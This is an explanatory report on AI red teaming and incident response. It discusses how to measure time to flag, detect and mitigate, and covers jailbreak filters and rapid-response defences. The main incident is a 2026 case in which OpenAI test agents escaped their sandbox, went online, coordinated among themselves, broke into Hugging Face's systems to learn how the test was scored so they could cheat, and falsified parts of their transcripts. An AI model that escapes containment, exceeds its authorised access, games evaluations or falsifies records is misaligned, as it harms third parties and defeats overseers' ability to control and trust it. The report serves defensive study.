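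Scripted attacks can also show which defence is responsible for a result. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) notes that breach and attack simulation is mature for networks but has a large gap for applications built on language models. It presents 17 scripted probes based on the security community OWASP's list of the ten most critical risks to such applications. The probes run against four purpose-built test systems, so that a company can learn which type of defence deals with which risk instead of getting only an overall coverage figure. The study then rewords the attacks to see how brittle that coverage is.

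Variations on a known attack deserve more attention when testing AI models than when testing networks, because they are easier to produce. An intruder has to write or buy a new backdoor to replace an old one, while someone with a blocked jailbreak can ask a second model for a hundred paraphrases. A filter that recognises only the exact text is therefore about as easy to evade as a rule that matches a file hash.

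*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. It also finds gaps in ATLAS's coverage of attacks that combine text with images or other media, and of systems with several cooperating agents. MITRE's later additions partly address the complaint about agents. ATT&CK also depends on documented attacks, but this limitation is probably more serious for AI. Fabian and Rosenblatt point out that ordinary defences are based on many past breaches, while real attacks on AI have so far been rare. Red teams therefore have far fewer real examples to copy when they emulate attackers who target AI.

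### Giving the red team a harmful goal

In an adversary simulation, the red team for the travel assistant would get a goal, such as obtaining other customers' bookings, and access to whatever an outsider can reach. The team might never touch the model, because a realistic attacker would use an employee's stolen password if it opened the booking database.

According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google's AI red team begins an exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what that attacker can do and what they want. It then uses current threat intelligence and recent research to look for ways to achieve the attacker's goal. When an attack on AI requires access to an internal system, the company's conventional red team may break in first and get the AI specialists into position. The rules of engagement forbid bribes, threats and access to real customer data, so the teams create synthetic accounts to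 attack.

The red team also keeps a detailed log and afterwards compares it with what the blue team detected and missed, which a success rate doesn't measure. Google doesn't share the results, so outsiders can't tell how often its defenders notice the attacks. By the definitions used here, its programme combines both tests, because the attacks include methods threat analysts see today and new ones attackers might try in future.

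Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) also favours testing whole products. It draws on the company's work on more than 100 products and describes the purpose of AI red teaming as going beyond tests of the model alone by "emulating real-world attacks against end-to-end systems". The word "emulating" doesn't establish whether this means threat emulation or adversary simulation.

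A simulation can also concern misuse, where the red team doesn't break into anything and instead uses the product for a harmful purpose. Ee and colleagues cite an exercise by RAND, a US research organisation, in which 14 groups of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Some groups had one of two language models as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts in security and biology then judged the plans. The internet-only groups showed how much an attacker could do without a model, so the difference was a measure of the help a model gave. (Ee and colleagues call them a "control group" in the scientific sense, which has nothing to do with the insiders who supervise a red-team exercise.)

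IAPS calls this adversary simulation, and the participants had a goal and the freedom to pursue it. But the exercise was designed to measure how dangerous the model is, not whether anyone would catch the people using it. A developer could test detection too, with fairly little extra work, by having such groups use ordinary accounts without telling its abuse monitoring staff. Some other employees would need to know about the exercise, because some developers may report serious misuse to the police.

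### Time to flag, time to detect and time to mitigate

Abuse monitoring often starts with software that flags an account or conversation as suspicious. Timing this step separately is useful. *Time to flag* runs from the red team's first action in scope until the software flags the activity. Time to detect still ends only when a person recognises an attack.

Time to mitigate ends when the attacker can do no further harm. That may be when the company closes an account, updates a filter or withdraws the model. In a hypothetical test of the travel assistant, the red team's goal is to copy the bookings of 50 synthetic customers.

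| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The red team opens an account and starts testing the assistant |
| 6 | A jailbreak gets the assistant to show another customer's booking |
| 8 | Monitoring flags the account |
| 20 | A reviewer reads the flag and recognises an attack |
| 21 | The company closes the account |
| 22 | The red team resumes from a new account |
| 30 | The red team has copied 50 bookings |
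| 44 | The company updates its filter to block the jailbreak |
| 46 | A reworded version gets past the filter |
| 50 | The company takes the assistant offline |

Time to flag is 8 hours and time to detect is 20. The company might report a time to mitigate of 1 hour, because it closed the account at hour 21, or of 24 hours, because it updated the filter at hour 44. But neither action stopped the red team, which could still do harm until hour 50. The time to mitigate is therefore 30 hours, and the red team had obtained its 50 bookings 20 hours before mitigation.

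If the company had taken the assistant offline at hour 21, it would have contained the attack 9 hours before the red team reached its goal, but it would also have cut off every customer because of one suspicious account. That is a hard decision for a night-shift reviewer, and an exercise like this can show whether the reviewer knows who is allowed to shut the assistant down.

The 12 hours between the flag and the reviewer are a delay that a test of the filter could never reveal.

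### Weaknesses without a complete fix

The company in the example blocked one version of the jailbreak and encountered another two hours later. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper led by the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, explains why this is likely. Developers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have worked for over a decade to make models robust to adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a model misidentifies them, but have made little progress.

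Conventional security also has classes of flaws that cannot be patched in general, such as Spectre, which affects modern processors. The industry blocks known Spectre attacks, adds safeguards that make others harder, and puts several layers of defence around the weak part. The SEI paper recommends treating AI weaknesses the same way and reporting each one as a class, with every working attack listed as a separate instance. In the travel example, the filter update at hour 44 closed one instance, so reporting only "fixed after 24 hours" would wrongly imply that the company had closed the class.

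Sometimes a problem can be fixed completely in the product but not in the model. If the booking software releases only the logged-in customer's bookings, a jailbroken assistant can't obtain anyone else's, even though the model is as easy to jailbreak as before. A red team that tested only the model would have had no reason to suggest this fix.

One developer's fix also doesn't reliably reach other developers. The SEI paper describes how researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told OpenAI, which patched the weakness. Google later released models with the same weakness.

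Released weights are the extreme case, because anyone can run the model on their own computer and remove its filters. The developer sees no traffic to flag and has no account to close. It may learn of misuse from the victims, but it can't recall the copies, so time to mitigate has no limit. A published model therefore has to be safe enough on the day of release, because the developer can't rely on detection and response as it partly can with a hosted product.

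*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how the developer of a hosted model might measure prevention and account closure separately. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each member gets and how long they take. Because bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score for each of those bans. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If a tester takes 40 hours to find a jailbreak and would have lost six accounts on the way, and each account takes 5 hours to replace, the estimated effort is 40 + 6 × 5 = 70 hours.

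This is a good way to estimate how much work an attacker faces, but it assumes that the company's systems and staff would have banned the accounts as planned. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer also updates its models every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks, and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. They describe the month as an arbitrary stand-in. A real developer that made such a promise could check it with a no-notice exercise, by letting a red team use a new jailbreak and timing the response.

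### Filters built from a few seen attacks

If developers can't prevent every jailbreak, they depend on stopping further attempts after they have seen the first. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works, using five kinds of defence and six known jailbreak strategies. The researchers gave each defence a few successful examples of each strategy. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each strategy, which the researchers used to build the defences.

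The best defense was a classifier, a model that sorts requests into harmful and harmless, trained on the imitations. Given one real example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same form by 99.6% on average, and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. The imitations lowered the average success rate across both sets of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%.

In this result, "unseen" means a new variant of a strategy the filter had already learned. For the strategy of writing requests in code, the filter learned from numerical character codes and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and the unseen variant used Morse code. The study supports the view that preparing for a known attack helps against similar ones, but it doesn't test any strategy outside the original six. Filters that searched for text patterns also did well against the forms they had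 seen but lost more of their effectiveness on the variants, much as network rules do when they match one tool.

Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, so they measured the quality of the response but not detection. They note that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause substantial harm, since an attacker then reaches the goal before the defenders have an example to learn from. Rapid response suits misuse that requires long use of a jailbroken model, which gives the defenders time to catch up.

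Later work has made the tests stricter. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) leaves an entire type of jailbreak out of the training data, tests the detector on that type, and repeats this for each type. This simulates an unexpected attack more closely than changing the cipher does, although researchers already know every type in the set.

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.999 for its detector on unseen attacks against models that read images as well as text. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.999 is close to perfect. Such a detector could still be hard to use for abuse monitoring. Suppose 100 attacks arrive among a million requests and the developer sets the detector to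 flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Reviewers would get about 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a single filter for ten attacks in succession without starting over, and found that the filter learned the new attacks while retaining what it had learned about earlier ones. This retention matters because attackers could otherwise return to older methods.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type that went into commercial use in 2026, a filter sold by the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies. When Sangfor's blue team confirms a new jailbreak technique or a new kind of harmful request, it supplies at least 30 examples. AI agents write about 4,000 training samples from them, check the samples and retrain the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, with about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90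 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These are the company's own figures.

The 16 to 24 hours cover the response to a confirmed failure, but much of the delay may come earlier. Sangfor's blue team learns of new jailbreaks from customers, internal red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. If a technique circulates for three weeks before the team hears of it, attackers will have had 22 days to use it even if the update takes only one day.

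The company learns about new kinds of harmful content mainly from its customers, for instance when a bank notices that the filter lets through requests for help with gambling. Software also looks for conversations unlike anything in the training data and passes a group of similar ones to the blue team once it contains at least 30. This threshold spares reviewers from checking isolated oddities, but an attacker who needs only 20 conversations could finish without triggering this alert. A red team could test this by pursuing a new kind of harm slowly and seeing whether anyone asks about it.

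### Whether AI needs its own methods

The SEI paper argues that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming. It replots the papers from an earlier review, 99 on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing on terms beforehand, scanning the system for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. This split suggests that many AI red teams would miss conventional attacks, such as the use of a stolen password, and many cyber red teams would miss attacks on the model, such as a jailbreak, although published papers are an imperfect guide to practice and Google's AI and cyber red teams already work together.

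The SEI paper recommends that red teams base their threat models on real attackers, with stated goals, resources and TTPs, and update them as new intelligence arrives. It repeats the criticism of jailbreak research that a forbidden answer may not help an attacker who could find it with a web search. RAND checked this directly with its internet-only groups.

In 2024 Ee and colleagues asked NIST to recommend adversary simulation with "well-resourced, persistent, and highly motivated" attackers. They suggested mixed groups of experts working for weeks to months, as in simulations of state-backed hackers. Because of the cost, they would reserve such exercises for threats that could plausibly be catastrophic. They put more weight on what an attacker might achieve than on what attackers have done so far. The SEI paper starts from known attackers but allows for speculative ones. The two positions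 are closer in practice than they sound, because so few attacks on AI have been recorded that a red team that only copied them would have little to do.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also describes a "critical disconnect" between cybersecurity practice and current AI red teaming. It proposes widening the scope further to include the hardware, networks, data and people around a model, and the assumptions behind the model's design.

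Others argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software. According to the SEI paper, they believe AI weaknesses need their own reporting centres and reward schemes for people who find them, and that forcing this work into cybersecurity's structure would stifle it during a period of rapid change. The paper replies that attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the AI or in the software. That is convincing for a product like the travel assistant, where the thief wants the refund and will use any method to get it.

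Applying these tests to AI is less convincing when nobody is attacking. A chatbot may give dangerous advice to a distressed user who isn't trying to get around its rules. The SEI paper advises red teams to consult psychologists about psychological harms. A developer can still measure how long its staff take to notice such a conversation by having testers play the user without warning the reviewers. But the testers have no intruder's techniques to copy, and closing the user's account might make matters worse.

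## How long AI developers took to notice real incidents

Google keeps the results of its AI red team's exercises private, but other developers have described real incidents that nobody had scripted or scheduled. In some, outsiders misused a model. In others, the developer's own AI agents exceeded the limits of their task, so the developer had to notice an attack coming from its own systems.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

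In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

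Anthropic itself noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long, but by then the group had already started its campaign. The report doesn't date the group's first request, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the time to detect. The detection date is also unclear. In the announcement published with the report, Anthropic says it first detected "suspicious activity" and only later determined what it was, so mid-September may be when the activity was first flagged, with recognition coming some days later.

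Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them and notified victims and the authorities. That was slow compared with the attack. In one example from the report, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. An attacker whose account stayed open for an extra day could have repeated this several times, although the report doesn't specify how long any account stayed open.

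The ten days also don't measure how long mitigation took. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to the victims' networks to other teams, and closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder who already has a working backdoor in a network. Only the victims could do that, and Anthropic's report doesn't give the dates when they did.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents taking the test from one another and from the internet, but some of them found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation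 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. The agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on Monday 13 July. The last action it recovered was at 14:14 that day, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the company's reconstruction. Detection and mitigation together therefore took about 58 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which isn't precise enough to show how long each took.

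Hugging Face credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with finding a connection between several of them. But according to its later reconstruction, as summarised by noze, several security tools produced signals that the company didn't prioritise highly enough or connect while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the connection emerged only near the end. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

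The lockout may also deserve less credit than it gets. METR found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. It suspects that some outside process killed them, but doesn't know what. Hugging Face's defenders therefore ended an attack that was already much weaker, and it might have done much more damage in the 58 hours if those agents had kept running.

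### What OpenAI had noticed earlier

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that its agents were leaving their test environment. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

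The agents then generated so much traffic that they brought down an internal server on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. The agents had done so on 26 June, nine days earlier. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, built a replacement server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

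Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The decision of 27 June was harder to get right at the time than it now appears, since agents taking a hacking test might be expected to scan a network. On 5 July, staff responded quickly once they understood that they had a break-in. However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another, so they repaired the server without investigating what the agents had been organising.

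On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI eventually discovered its link to the attack on Hugging Face while investigating an attack by agents on its own infrastructure. Its monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity by those agents at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.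 Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

### Two cases with fewer dates

OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about this in August. If it recognised the problem when it first learned of the access, its time to detect was between 44 and 74 days, depending on the day in August. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Until then, government staff had no reason to check for damage unless they had noticed the access themselves.

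Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had been involved in incidents during evaluations, the earliest of them in April. It therefore took at most about four months to notice each incident, but it could have found each one within a day and spent the rest of the time investigating.

The table puts the cases together. A dash means that the dates above don't settle the point.

| Incident | First action | Who recognised it, and when | What ended it | Time to detect | Time to mitigate |
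|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | – | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | Anthropic closed accounts over ten days; access to victims' networks may have continued | Cannot be computed | Cannot be computed |
| Hugging Face intrusion, for Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Many agents stopped on 12 July; Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July | Under 58 hours | Cannot be computed separately |
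| Hugging Face intrusion, for OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, 20 July | As above | About 9 days | None, because the attack had ended a week earlier |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, August | – | 44 to 74 days | Cannot be computed |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April 2026 | Anthropic, by 30 July | – | Cannot be computed; at most about four months | Cannot be computed |

### How incidents differ from exercises

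In an exercise, the red team and the control group can agree beforehand which action to measure detection time from, but investigators of a real incident choose the starting point afterwards, and their choice can greatly change the result. OpenAI took about 9 days to recognise the Hugging Face intrusion, measured from when the agents got into Hugging Face, or about 12 days from when they regained internet access on 8 July. Measuring from the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May gives 55 days, but that treats several separate runs as a single attack.

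A real incident also has no control group, the insiders who know about a planned attack in an exercise. Such a group could have told OpenAI and Hugging Face on the first day that they were looking at the same incident. The companies needed four days after the public disclosure to work this out. The lack of a control group may also have affected the decision of 27 June. The responders knew that the activity came from an approved evaluation, which could easily have reassured them, although nobody had approved what the agents were doing.

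The records are also worse than a red team's log, which gives the time of each action. METR received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work without times for individual actions, and had to reconstruct the times. The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation, so the detection times above depend on OpenAI's own account. METR has called for independent investigations after incidents of this kind, and The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

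For calculating an average, the most serious difference between exercises and real incidents is that real incidents are counted only if someone discovers them. A company that runs five exercises and detects four knows that it missed one, but nobody knows how many real incidents AI developers have missed, so their miss rate can't be calculated. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a milder form of this problem when it ran cyber evaluations on five models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that all five tried to cheat, in 8% to 14% of cases, and that the institute called these counts a lower bound.

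Recent incidents look especially quick to detect for the same reason. An incident that began on 1 September 2026 can appear in a list compiled on 7 October only if somebody noticed it within 36 days. September incidents that take longer to notice will be added later, if at all. A developer's average time to detect may therefore seem to be falling only because the list is still incomplete.

These cases are better evidence of where detection broke down. OpenAI's tools raised an alert in June and Hugging Face's raised several during the attack, but the activity continued at both companies. CISA found the same failure at the government organisation it tested.

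### Replaying an incident

Planners can turn a published incident into an emulation plan fairly quickly. OpenAI's report lists events with their times, and a planner could match those events to techniques in ATT&CK or ATLAS. The security software company Elastic has already matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules. Anthropic says it has built the pattern of the GTG-1002 attack into its controls.

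OpenAI would probably learn most from replaying the events of 27 June. Testers could run scripted agents in a sealed copy of the research network, with a dummy server in place of Hugging Face, and trigger the same kind of alert without telling the on-call staff. The test would show whether the staff now stop the run, how long they take, and whether anyone thinks to warn Hugging Face.

OpenAI has already done something similar with software, feeding recorded runs from the incident to a review system that it uses in its products, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is encouraging, but the people on duty on 27 June also had a warning and let the run continue. Recordings can't show what the agents would have tried next if the system had blocked them.

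The events of early July suggest that the agents would have tried something else. After OpenAI rebuilt its server on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. A replay of the earlier break-in would probably have failed then too, and OpenAI could have reported that its repair worked. The agents got out about 35 hours later. They also rebuilt their message board "through a completely different mechanism", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). A faithful replay would have tested only the route that OpenAI knew about, which the repair had closed.

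The attack was arguably less novel than it sounds. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques "mundane" and says the new element was an agent combining them without supervision. The alerts partly support this. OpenAI's tools reacted to a network scan, a server failure and odd account activity, all of which a SOC might see in an ordinary intrusion. Replaying the attack with variations could therefore test a developer's rules for such behaviour, but not how agents would respond to a repair.

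OpenAI now recommends that organisations continuously have their own red-team AI agents try to break the most important protections in their systems. If those agents can choose their methods, this is adversary simulation, and it might have found the second way out before 8 July. But somebody still has to tell the agents which protections to attack. ExploitGym's tasks called for exploits against particular programs, and the agents targeted Hugging Face only because they inferred that doing so might help them pass. A red team told to escape from the test environment could miss the danger of agents choosing a target nobody assigned, because its own goal would already be set.
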